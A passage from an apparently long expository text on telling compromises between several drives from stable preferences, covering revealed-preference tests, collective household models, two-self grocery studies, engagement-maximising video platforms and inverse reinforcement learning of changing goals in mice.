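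A change in the worker's incentives can have side effects too. If the manager doubles the pressure and the strain at home doubles her reluctance, she stays at three hours, as she did with the busy season and the new baby. The engineers can avoid mistaking this for a liking for three hours by asking her to choose between three hours and four, since she would now pick three 88% of the time. The extra pressure might instead make her resent her employer so much that her standing matters less to her, which would change the drive the engineers were trying to measure.

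Removing an incentive can make behaviour stronger at first. Brown's 1961 textbook, *The Motivation of Behavior*, describes an experiment in which 81 rats had learned to press a bar for food. When the food stopped, the average force of their presses rose from 28 grams to 35.9 and stayed above 28 until about the seventeenth trial. Brown thinks frustration may add to drive, but he admits the rats may simply have learned that a harder press sometimes works. The worker could similarly check her messages more often in the first weeks of a new policy to find out whether her manager means it.

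People may also adjust slowly. Suppose the pressure drops to zero and each Sunday she moves halfway from her current hours to her new best choice. She works 1.5 hours on the first Sunday and 0.75 on the second. If the engineers stop collecting data after one Sunday, she will look like someone with a liking of strength m = 1, who would stay at 1.5 hours. They should wait until her hours level off.

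What happens between tests can also matter. Redd trained 36 rats in the conflict, then kept one group in the alley, one at home with food and one at home without it. The rats that had gone hungry at home returned to the food in fewer trials than those that had been able to eat. He suggests that hunger had become a signal of the shock and lost this meaning when the rats felt hungry in safety. A second experiment with 52 rats found no difference between one and two days away, which makes stronger hunger a less likely explanation. If the worker spends a month's leave ignoring her messages, the same pressure may affect her less when she comes back.

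Some of these tests are wrong to run on people. An employer who doubles the pressure on a worker harms her, and perhaps her children, to get data for improving a scheduling assistant, and a researcher shouldn't strengthen a smoker's craving to see whether she smokes more. Tests that offer relief are easier to justify, such as lifting the pressure on the worker, giving her credit for a free Sunday, or letting her lock her own account. She should know she is taking part and be free to stop, although knowing may change what she does. If the manager won't lift the pressure, the engineers can look for Sundays when he was on holiday, as long as they can establish that his absence was the relevant difference.

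## Test shopping and viewing records for one self or two

The tests for the worker require changing her incentives or at least questioning her. Companies more often have only records, such as receipts and viewing histories. Prices and offers vary in these records even though no one is running an experiment, and economists use that variation to check whether one stable preference could have produced everything a person bought.

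### The test for one stable preference

Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more. She has revealed that she likes A at least as much as B. If she also reveals that she likes B at least as much as C, she has indirectly revealed that she likes A at least as much as C. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* states that if she has revealed, directly or through such a chain, that she likes A at least as much as B, she never buys B when A would have cost less. If she did, she would be paying more for a basket she had revealed she likes no better than A.

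Here is a shopper who violates the axiom:

| Month | Price of a salad | Price of a packet of biscuits | What she buys | What it costs | Cost of the other month's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | £1 | £2 | 2 salads, 4 packets | £10 | £8 |
| January | £2 | £1 | 4 salads, 2 packets | £10 | £8 |

In December she spent £10 on the December basket when she could have bought the January basket for £8, so she must prefer the December basket. In January she could have bought the December basket for £8 but chose the January one, so she must prefer the January basket. No single stable preference fits both months.

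For longer records, a program looks for two positive numbers for each month t: a level of satisfaction U and the worth of an extra pound, λ. For every pair of months s and t, they must satisfy

U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at month t's prices − cost of basket t at month t's prices)

Varian showed in 1982 that such numbers exist if and only if the purchases satisfy the axiom. For this shopper, the bracket is −2 in both directions, so each month's purchases would have to satisfy her less than the other's, which is impossible.

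Economists measure the size of a violation with the *Afriat index*, which shows how far they would have to shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. Her index is 0.8, because with £8 instead of £10 she could only just have afforded the other basket. A fully consistent shopper has an index of 1.

A New Year's resolution would explain her purchases, with her taste for biscuits counting for more in December and her wish to be healthy counting for more in January. But she would also fail the test if she had one stable preference and bought the December biscuits for guests. The guests would be a hidden context, something that affected her choices but is missing from the records. The worker would look just as inconsistent if the pressure on her doubled and nobody recorded it, since she would choose three hours one month and six the next from the same options.

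A compromise can also pass the test. Suppose the shopper's two drives split her budget equally in both months. She buys 5 salads and 2½ packets in December, then 2½ salads and 5 packets in January. Each basket would have cost £12.50 in the other month, so she never turned down one she could afford, and her purchases are consistent. In general, drives with fixed trade-off weights add up to a single utility function, and the test checks whether choices fit such a function. It can detect a change in the weights, but it can't show that someone with steady weights is compromising.

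Some shopping records will pass the test whatever the shopper buys. If the prices of salads and biscuits always rise and fall in proportion, and she spends her whole budget each time, none of her purchases can contradict each other. A pass is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless relative prices have changed enough for an inconsistent shopper to fail.

### Two people with one budget

Economists developed the two-preference version of the test for couples, where there really are two people. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, assume only that a household's decisions are efficient: no other way of spending the money would suit one partner better without suiting the other worse. They call this the *collective* model. A household of this kind acts as if it maximised

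μ × (her utility) + (1 − μ) × (his utility)

where μ is her bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1 that can change with prices and incomes.

The test uses how purchases respond to prices. For one person with a stable preference, these responses are symmetric. If a £1 rise in the price of coffee leads her to buy two more cups of tea, a £1 rise in the price of tea leads her to buy two more cups of coffee, provided someone compensates her each time for her lost purchasing power.

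In a couple, a price change can also shift the bargaining weight. Suppose she drinks tea, he drinks coffee, and a higher coffee price strengthens her position enough to add one cup of tea and remove one of coffee. A change in the price of tea doesn't shift the bargaining weight. Tea now rises by three cups when coffee becomes more expensive, while coffee rises by only two when tea does, so the responses are no longer symmetric.

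The collective model still restricts what can happen. Write the response of good i to the price of good j as

sᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the symmetric response with the weight held fixed, aᵢ is the effect of the weight on purchases of good i, and bⱼ is the effect of price j on the weight. The products aᵢbⱼ form a matrix of rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers. A shift in power between two people therefore moves their purchases along one line, towards her tastes or his, whichever price changes. Each further decision-maker can add one to the rank. Any table of responses for two or three goods can be split into a symmetric part and a rank-one part, so the test needs more than three goods.

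Browning and Chiappori applied the test to surveys of household spending in Canada. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected the idea that a couple's spending depends only on their total income, regardless of which partner receives it. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

The people living alone are a useful control, because if they had failed too, the statistical method might have been at fault. One stable preference was enough to describe them, which counts against the idea that each person contains two selves. But a comparison between households could still miss changes within one person from month to month. Looking for those changes requires following the same people for years.

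### A healthy self and an unhealthy self

Cherchye et al. (2020), in *A new year, a new you?*, apply the collective model to a single person. They followed 3,645 people in Britain who lived alone and scanned all the groceries they brought home between 2005 and 2011. Because these people lived alone, any bargaining could not be between members of a household. Each person had at least 24 months of recorded purchases. According to the 2019 draft, they grouped 113,025 products into 85 goods and ranked these by a score that the UK government uses to restrict food advertising to children.

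People's diets varied about as much over time as they did from one person to another. The table gives the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, in percentage points:

| Share of calories from | Within a person, by week | Between people, by week | Within a person, by month | Between people, by month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy foods | 20.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Added sugar | 11.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
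| Saturated fat | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The researchers used monthly totals so that eating cake one day and abstaining the next would cancel out. Diets were healthiest in January and usually got worse during the year. From the first quarter to the last, the share of calories from healthy foods fell by a median of about 5 percentage points, which is also the difference between people of normal weight (51%) and a group of obese people (46%).

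In the model, each person has a healthy self, which cares only about healthy foods, and an unhealthy self, which cares only about all other foods. Both have stable preferences, and they divide the food budget through a bargain whose terms can change every month. μ is the healthy self's bargaining weight, like that of one partner in a couple.

For given prices and a given budget, a larger μ always means a larger share of spending on healthy food, so the share shows whether the weight has risen or fallen. In the simplest case, each self's utility is the logarithm of the amount it gets, and the share equals the weight. The shopper with the resolution spent £2 of her £10 on salad in December and £8 in January, so her μ rose from 0.2 to 0.8. With other utility functions the share also depends on prices, so the researchers had to account for prices before treating a change in spending as a change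 in weight.

In a 2019 draft, Cherchye et al. report that the median person devoted 52% of spending to healthy foods under average conditions. A person's share varied from month to month with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. Prices, food budgets, advertising and weather explained about a fifth of the variation within individuals, and removing their effects lowered the standard deviation to 7.6 points. Christmas, Easter and birthdays accounted for little of the remaining variation.

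### How often each model passes

The two-self test applies the axiom to each basket separately. Purchases of healthy food must be consistent with one another, and so must purchases of unhealthy food, but the split between the baskets can be anything. Almost 20% of people passed exactly. The others came close, and on average a 1% change in their budgets would have removed the contradictions.

The one-self model, in which each person has a single utility function over all 85 goods, passed only about half as often as the two-self model. The two-self model also had a strictly higher Afriat index for around two thirds of people, while the one-self model did at least as well for the rest.

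To measure the power of the two-self test, Cherchye and colleagues generated 200 series of random purchases for each person, using the prices and budgets that person had faced and leaving the usual number of goods unbought. They then counted how many random series were more consistent than the real one. For most people, almost none were, so the high scores aren't just a result of prices that changed too little to reveal inconsistent choices.

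Random shopping is an easy benchmark to beat, though, because real people buy the same bread and milk every month out of habit, which makes their purchases more consistent however many selves they have. The researchers also ran the power check only on the two-self model, so it doesn't show how much harder the one-self test is to pass.

### Objection: the second self only adds flexibility

A sceptic could say that the two-self model fits better because it is more flexible. For example, the shopper with the salads and biscuits fails the one-self test, but if salad is the only healthy food and biscuits are the only unhealthy one, any record would pass the two-self test. Each self simply wants more of its one good, so a change in μ can account for any split between the two.

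With 85 goods, the two-self model can fail, sometimes where the one-self model passes. Suppose she buys apples and pears at the prices and in the quantities shown in the first table. She also buys 20 packets of crisps in January and none in December, at £1 a packet in both months. Her fruit purchases contradict each other, so the healthy self is inconsistent. But her whole January basket would have cost £28 at December prices, and she spent only £10 that month, so she didn't turn down a basket she could have bought. A single preference could explain both months, perhaps because crisps change which fruit she fancies. The two-self model rules this out because it assumes that crisps don't affect the healthy self's preferences.

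So neither model is a looser version of the other. Cherchye and colleagues also point out that holding μ constant in the two-self model gives a one-self model with the same strict separation between healthy and unhealthy foods, and that this model fits even worse than the ordinary one-self model. Comparing the two-self model with its constant-μ version is the most useful way to detect a compromise, because they differ only in whether the weight can change.

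But the two-self model had another advantage, a setting that the one-self model lacked. The researchers classed 34 goods as healthy and 24 as unhealthy for everyone. For the remaining 27, they set each person's dividing line wherever the two-self model fit best. People do disagree about whether rice or yogurt is healthy, but adjusting the line could improve only the two-self model's fit. When the researchers used the government's dividing line instead, the unexplained monthly variation was 7.9 percentage points, barely different from 7.6. That supports their finding that diets fluctuate, but it doesn't show how much of the two-self model's advantage in fit would remain with that line.

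A fairer test would subtract from each model's pass rate the rate at which random purchases pass it. An even better test would fit both models to some of a person's months and predict the others. The freedom of μ is a weakness in that test because four fifths of the variation has no recorded cause. Although the model can describe last October's biscuit purchases, it gives little idea of next October's. The compromise explanation of the worker's behavior gave a more precise prediction, because the engineers knew how far each weight had moved.

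### When more viewing means less benefit

Supermarket records include prices to compare, but a video platform usually charges nothing per video, so its engineers rely mostly on clicks and viewing times. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

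Their model divides the viewer into an impulsive *system 1* and a considered *system 2*. She watches a series of items, and three numbers describe them:

- The value v is what an item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested. Each item also costs W, the worth of whatever else she could be doing.
- The span q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- The moreishness p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop.

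A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, she keeps watching for as long as system 1 does, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average and costs her W each time. So

average viewing = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the site at all, and it stays away if the average benefit would be negative.

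Greater span and greater moreishness both lengthen a session, but only span makes it more worthwhile. Let v = 4 and W = 1. A viewer with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 watches 5 + 1 = 6 items on average and gains 15 − 1 = 14. A viewer with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 also watches 2 + 4 = 6 items on average but gains only 6 − 4 = 2. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform with only session lengths could not tell these viewers apart even after ten years, which is the same problem the assistant had with ten years of the worker's Sundays.

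Suppose the platform now tries different videos and keeps whatever people watch for longest. Starting with q = 0.8, v = 4 and W = 1, it makes its videos more moreish. In the third column their value stays at 4. In the last column the more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so v = 4 + 0.8p:

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Benefit if value stays the same | Benefit if value rises too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
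| 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 | 14.2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If value stays the same, every increase in viewing makes her worse off. If value rises with moreishness, she gains at first and then loses. In both cases, viewing grows until the site is no longer worth opening, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, either way, a platform that maximises viewing reduces her benefit to exactly zero. They suggest this could be why some people who announce they are deleting their accounts had been among the heaviest users.

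The platform in this argument tries to make viewers happy and assumes that they watch what they want to watch. If no video appeals to system 1, and videos with a greater span are also more valuable, this assumption works and longer sessions mean happier viewers. But even without system 1, replacing a few excellent videos with a long run of mediocre ones can lengthen sessions and leave viewers worse off. The same rule for choosing videos can therefore help viewers on one site and harm them on another, depending on which videos are available.

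Engineers can separate p from q by interrupting each automatic move to the next video with a pause long enough for system 2 to take over. In the model, the viewer who gained 14 would then watch 5 items on average instead of 6, while the one who gained 2 would watch 2. A real pause may not completely stop system 1 from acting, and a viewer might end a session early just because the pauses annoy her. Still, a large drop in viewing would be a reason not to count her long sessions as evidence of what she wants.

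The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that each item is an independent draw from the same pool and that system 2 loses interest all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues show that behaviour is similar when interest fades gradually. They don't fit either version to data from real viewers.

### What it costs to steer the feed

Viewers who know that a platform learns from their behaviour can try to teach it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much effort this takes. In the model, a viewer's system 2 decides whether to open an item, and her system 1 decides how long she stays. The platform recommends whatever it expects to keep her longest, based on what it has learned about how similar viewers behave.

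One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens for 40 minutes on average when she accepts a recommendation of the singer and 16 when she accepts a calm one, and she always accepts the calm ones. If she always accepts the singer too, the platform has no reason to offer anything else. For calm recommendations to produce more listening time on average, she has to accept fewer than 16/40, or 40%, of the singer recommendations. If accepting a singer recommendation is worth 1 to her, she gives up more than 0.6 on average each time the platform offers one.

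She makes this sacrifice now for better recommendations later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Shirali proves that users who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the platform toward their interests, while the behaviour of less patient users ends up serving the platform's. This horizon can be long, and steering is harder when many other users really want the tempting item, because the platform starts from the possibility that she is one of them.

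A signal that takes a little effort to send can shorten the horizon considerably. If the platform adds a button that has no function beyond requiring an extra click, she can use it to show that she doesn't want an item while giving up fewer things she would enjoy. The proofs assume that she can stick to a strategy and that the platform responds to it perfectly, so they don't establish how well a button would work on a real site.

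Strategic behaviour can also make a compromise look like a preference. The music listener turns down a singer she loves in order to influence the platform. A reward model trained on her refusals would learn that she dislikes the singer, and might then leave the singer's songs out of a party playlist. Her wishes also depend on context. She would happily listen to the singer all evening when relaxing at home, so interpreting a refusal requires knowing whether she was working.

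### Engagement compared with what people say

Experiments that take people off social media provide some evidence that time spent on a site is a poor measure of its benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two, published in 2016 and 2022, in which people who were induced to stop didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. But happiness isn't all that people want from a site. Someone may be glad to have an account that lets her follow her grandchildren, even if it doesn't improve her mood. The experiments also don't show which videos people would rather have watched on the site.

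The British shoppers provide a more direct comparison, because many of them also answered questions about their attitudes. People who expressed an above-median preference for healthy food spent a larger share of their food budget on it than the others did (52.7% against 48.2%). But this gap of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than the typical monthly variation in one person's spending, so one month's record could easily give the wrong impression of someone's stated preference.

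Their answers also give the two-self model some support from outside the purchase data. People who described themselves as more impulsive had more unexplained variation from month to month, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points against 7.4. That difference is too small to show that impulses cause most of the variation. The gap between income groups was larger, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points for the poorest fifth and 6.5 for the richest. Cherchye and colleagues mention research suggesting that the strain of poverty weakens self-control, but poorer people may also have more disruptions that don't appear in shopping records.

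A platform could make a closer comparison by asking a sample of viewers, a day after they watched a video, whether they were glad they had. It could then check whether the videos people watched longest were also the ones they were glad to have watched. The answers would have the weaknesses of any self-report, but unlike those from a happiness survey, they would be about individual videos.

### Objection: system 2 isn't the real person

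Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones and system 1 as an obstacle to them. This assumption comes from their formula for benefit, which leaves out anything system 1 enjoys. The viewing data don't require it. Suppose instead that each item in the second phase is worth e to the viewer. Her loss on those items is then p(W − e)/(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and e = 0.5, her benefit in the third column of the table rises from 6 to 10.5. If e is greater than W, extra viewing never hurts her, and the platform was right to encourage it.

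The best argument for siding with system 2 is that people sometimes side with it themselves. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the guest who hopes her host will move the crisps has a desire that she doesn't want to act on. A request for a smaller menu, of the kind Gul and Pesendorfer study, would be good evidence of this. But other guests are happy to finish the bowl, and they would behave the same way at the party. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (2022) elicits people's own judgements about self-control and spontaneity, which leaves room for someone to value acting on a whim.

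Cherchye and colleagues are more cautious about the healthy self. They say they can't tell whether a person whose diet is always unhealthy lacks self-control or just likes that food. They interpret only changes over time as partly a failure of self-control, and even those could have another cause. For example, a man who eats badly every December may have planned to do so because he enjoys it at Christmas.

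The considered self can also give in to an outside incentive. On Saturday night the worker may calmly plan three hours at her desk because her manager will notice, and on Sunday morning she may feel a sudden urge to take the children to the park. An assistant that always trusted system 2 would hold her to the three hours and treat the park as a lapse. If she instead plans a free day and then can't stop checking her messages, the same rule would protect her time with her family. The engineers need her own view of both the plan and the impulse to know which drive she endorses.

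## Recover several drives from demonstrations

Cherchye and colleagues assumed that each shopper had a healthy self and an unhealthy one. Inverse reinforcement learning can start with fewer assumptions. If the strength of each drive varies during the demonstrations, a program can try to infer both the goal of each drive and its strength at a given moment. Much of this research is on mice, which can't report their goals.

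### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replace the single reward with a few *goal maps*. A goal map gives a reward to every place the animal can be. A "water" map, for instance, might give a high reward to a drinking port and almost nothing to other places. The animal's reward for being in place s at time t is

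rₜ(s) = α₁(t)·u₁(s) + α₂(t)·u₂(s) + … + α_K(t)·u_K(s)

Each u is a fixed goal map, and each α is that map's weight at time t. This has the same form as the worker's drives and trade-off weights, with time in place of context. The program is given neither the maps nor the weights, so some mixtures of the maps could fit just as well.

Using only a few maps keeps the number of unknowns manageable. If every place in a 127-place maze could have a new reward each second, a 20-second run would have 2,540 rewards to estimate. Two maps and their weights, one for each second, need only 2 × (127 + 20) = 294 numbers. The method also assumes that weights drift slowly, as thirst and tiredness usually do, so each weight equals its value one step earlier plus a small random change with standard deviation σ.

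The estimation goes like this:

1. Start with random maps and weights.
2. Work out how an animal with these rewards would move, assuming that it plans ahead and follows an exponential choice rule.
3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the observed moves more probable, with a penalty for large rewards.
4. Keep the maps fixed and adjust the weights in the same way, with a penalty for abrupt changes.
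5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving.
6. Try other values of K, σ and the remaining settings, and keep those that best predict runs left out of the fitting.

In a simulated five-by-five grid where the true maps were known, 200 runs were enough to recover both the maps and the weights. Doubling a map and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged, so Ashwood and colleagues had to rescale their results before comparing them with the truth.

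### Thirsty mice and sated mice

The mouse data come from a 2021 experiment by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues, who let mice roam for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 nodes. Ten mice were thirsty and could drink from a port at the end of one branch. Ten others had free access to water beforehand, and their maze had no port. Ashwood and colleagues selected runs that followed similar paths, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, and kept a fifth of each set for testing.

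The thirsty mice had a water map that peaked at the port and a home map that peaked at the entrance, which led back to their home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds the entrance became more rewarding than the port. The sated mice also had a home map, but their other map, which Ashwood and colleagues call an "explore" map, had rewards at many places in the maze and a very low reward at the entrance. In both groups, the method predicted the test runs much better than two established methods that assume a fixed reward.

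The worker's engineers want an experiment in which one drive is present in one group and absent in the other. Here the sated mice lacked a port as well as thirst, so the groups differed in more than the drive. A third group, sated but with a port, would show whether the water map depends on thirst.

The timing is also hard to interpret. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling water weight to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is very little time for a mouse to get tired. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty. A drop in the water weight shows that the mouse has stopped heading for water, but the mouse may still want it.

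### Models that switch between drives

Several goal maps can influence the animal at once, but other models assume that only one drive controls it at a time and that the animal switches between drives. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) give each drive, which they call an intention, its own reward. The chance of switching depends only on the current intention. Their program, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, estimates how likely each intention was at every step, refits each reward to the steps where that intention was likely, and repeats.

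On the same mouse runs, this method found a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention in the thirsty mice, and an "exploring" and a "tired" one in the sated mice. It also predicted the test runs better than the dynamic method did. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that drives change in sudden steps. But their method also did better in a simulated grid when both methods had only one fixed reward and nothing to switch between, so part of its advantage comes from a better way of solving for the reward.

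A mouse is more likely to switch goals at the water port than halfway down a corridor. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the chance of switching depend on where the animal is and the reward depend on where it has just been. They tested five models on a simulated animal that could drink only once per visit to the port. All four switching models predicted its behavior better than the single-reward model, but only the one with both additions recovered the true rewards.

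Some drives build up over a much longer history. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) estimate the probability of each intention with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. Their model came closer than hierarchical inverse Q-learning to the true behaviour under both intentions. A model with one reward was slightly better than theirs at matching the goal-seeking behaviour (an error of 2.06 against 2.40) but worse at matching the giving up (6.74 against 5.60). A single learned reward can therefore describe one drive well and largely miss another.

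The four methods found different numbers of drives in the thirsty mice:

| Method | How the drives change | Maze data | Drives found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | Weights drift | 200 similar runs of about 20 steps | Water, home |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Sudden switches that depend on the current drive | The same 200 runs | Thirsty, tired |
| Switching rewards with history | Sudden switches that also depend on place | 238 stretches of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |
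| Recurrent intention switching | Probabilities that depend on the whole run so far | The same 238 stretches | Water, home, explore |

Thirsty mice apparently explore too. The dynamic method may have missed this because selecting similar runs removed most of the wandering.

Sheng and colleagues report the average log probability that each model assigned to the mice's actual moves. It was −0.87 for their model with a single intention, −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues, and −0.65 for the recurrent model with three intentions. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probabilities of the actual move were 42%, 48% and 52%, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

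The last step may be partly an artefact. The recurrent network receives the mouse's current move along with its position, so its estimate of the current intention can depend on the move it is supposed to predict. Unless the scoring removed this information, some of the gain comes from having that move as an input.

### Tell switching from blending

Suppose one mouse alternates between two drives, drinking when it is thirsty and exploring when it is curious. A second mouse always feels both drives equally and chooses at random each minute whether to drink or explore. Both spend half their time drinking and half exploring. If the first mouse has a 10% chance of changing drives each minute, it repeats its last act 90% of the time, and its bouts last ten minutes on average. The second mouse repeats its last act half the time, and its bouts average two minutes. If the first mouse had a 50% chance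 of changing drives each minute, no record of their acts could distinguish the two.

Blending is easier to recognise when there is a middle option that neither drive would choose alone. Suppose the worker cared only about her standing on half of her Sundays and only about her family on the other half. She would usually work six hours on the Sundays when she cared about her standing and none or one on the others, so she would average 3.1 hours but almost never work three. Since she works three hours on 56% of Sundays, she must be blending the two drives, unless she likes working three hours for its own sake.

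A switching model handles this case badly. Because it allows only one reward at a time, it would give the worker's ordinary Sundays a separate reward that peaks at three hours. The engineers would have several learned rewards instead of one, but they would still have recorded the compromise as a preference. Something similar may have happened with the mice. In the explore mode that Ke and colleagues found, arriving at the water port still earned 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so thirst still seems to partly drive the mice in that mode.

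Averages can produce the opposite mistake, making sudden switches look like a blend of drives. Suppose 100 mice each turn suddenly from water to home, at times spread evenly between four and eight seconds into a run. At six seconds half have turned, so the average suggests an even conflict between the two drives that no individual mouse has. The dynamic method is open to this mistake because it fits one set of weights to all the runs in a group. The model of Zhu and colleagues assumes sudden switches, yet the average probability of its "thirsty" intention also falls gradually over the run. Engineers have to look at individual records to tell switching from blending. They can fit a model of each kind with the same solver, simulate behaviour from both, and compare the simulated bout lengths and frequency of middle options with the real data.

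The case for blending is strongest for movement. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, point out that an animal can sniff while walking or sitting, and that a mouse grooming its side may be combining a grooming movement with a turn. A model that gives each moment one label needs a new label for every combination. They instead model behaviour as a mixture of reusable *motifs* whose weights change smoothly. But a mouse can blend two movements while pursuing a single goal, so finding smooth mixtures of movements doesn't settle whether its drives blend.

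### Tell a drive from a constraint

People also avoid some options because those options are closed to them. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate such constraints from preferences by observing people who want different things. Their program sorts unlabelled paths into groups with similar aims, estimates each group's trade-off weights, and looks for places that are off limits to everyone. The probability of a path is

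P(path) = e^R(path) / the sum of e^R over all allowed paths

and a path through a forbidden place has probability zero.

For example, suppose hikers can choose among four equally good routes, one of which crosses a stream, and none of 20 recorded hikes crosses it. Each recorded hike has a probability of 1/4 if the stream is open and 1/3 if it is closed. Closing the stream therefore raises the log probability of all 20 hikes by 20 × ln(4/3), or about 5.8, which is good evidence of a constraint. If the stream route were already worth 3 less than the others, closing it would raise the log probability by only 0.3, because few hikers would have taken it anyway.

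Forbidding a place nobody visited can never make the recorded paths less probable, so the program adds a constraint only if it raises their probability by a minimum amount. Shah and colleagues tested the program on a simulated six-by-six grid, with ten paths by walkers who liked grass and ten by walkers who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but also marked several dry squares that neither group had happened to visit.

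Observing hikers with different aims helps because some may have a strong reason to cross a stream. But if they all hate wet feet, they will avoid even a stream they are allowed to cross. Strengthening the incentive to cross shows whether a constraint or a drive is keeping them out, because a large enough incentive will outweigh a drive but not a constraint.

The table applies this to the worker. In the third column, her building closes after three hours. In the fourth, it stays open, but each hour beyond the third costs her an extra 10, perhaps because she would miss dinner with her children:

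| Pressure | Ordinary compromise | Building closes after 3 hours | Strong dislike of going past 3 hours | Liking for 3 hours, indifferent to pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Lowering the pressure distinguishes the liking from the other explanations, and raising it to 12 rules out the ordinary compromise. The strong dislike starts to give way only above 16, so an observer who stopped at 12 would mistake it for a constraint. Engineers shouldn't put that much pressure on someone to tell the two apart, and here they can check when the building closes instead.

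A learned reward can also make a constraint look like a preference. In Ke and colleagues' explore mode, the learned reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. They attribute this to the 90-second rule, which made waiting pointless. Someone who didn't know the rule could conclude from these rewards that mice dislike staying near water, and would then predict their behavior poorly at a port that never ran dry.

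### Choices that affect the answer

Engineers must first choose the number of drives. For the maze data, Ashwood and colleagues used two maps, because predictions of the test runs began to level off at two for the thirsty mice and were best with two for the sated ones. Zhu and colleagues also chose two, using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter. With the longer recordings, Ke and colleagues tried two to five and found three fitted best.

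Prediction on test data may not give a clear stopping point. In the recurrent model, the average log-probability kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions:

| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse maze, test data | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

They chose three intentions, partly because they saw the gains level off from four, although the score was still rising at six. On recordings of a human-controlled robot arm, the score rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, but those beyond the fourth described brief adjustments of the gripper. A better rule for identifying compromises is to keep a drive only if someone can name an incentive that should strengthen or weaken it.

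The assumption about how weights change can determine whether a program finds blending. Suppose a weight falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. With σ = 0.1, the dynamic method's penalty for this fall is 1/(2σ²) = 50, while the penalty for spreading it over ten steps is only 5. The program would choose the sudden fall only if it explained the behaviour better by more than 45 units of log-probability. With σ = 1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.05, so the choice can depend on the data. Zhu and colleagues varied σ from 0.01 to 10 in a simulated grid and found that it made little difference to prediction once there were enough runs, but engineers should still check whether σ changes the inferred weights.

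Researchers should also test the drives in a context they didn't use for fitting. The maze studies tested their models on runs by mice in the same condition as those in the training data. A harder test would be to take the water and home maps from the thirsty mice, set the water weight to zero, and predict what sated mice do. The remaining map draws mice towards the entrance, so it would predict that sated mice stay near home, but they explored instead.

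Several signs suggest that a model has found something other than drives:

- **The maps change with the random seed.** These programs start from random guesses and can settle on different answers. If ten starts predict equally well but give different maps, the data don't identify the drives.
- **Two maps are nearly the same.** When Ashwood and colleagues fitted a third map to the thirsty mice, it only repeated the water map.
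- **A drive is active only for scattered moments,** and removing it hardly affects the predictions for new animals or new people. It is probably absorbing noise.
- **A drive has no goal.** In another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the one with water changed from time to time. One of the three intentions was "disengaged", in which mice chose more or less at random after a mistake. This may be a good description of inattention, but it isn't something the mice wanted.

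### What good prediction proves

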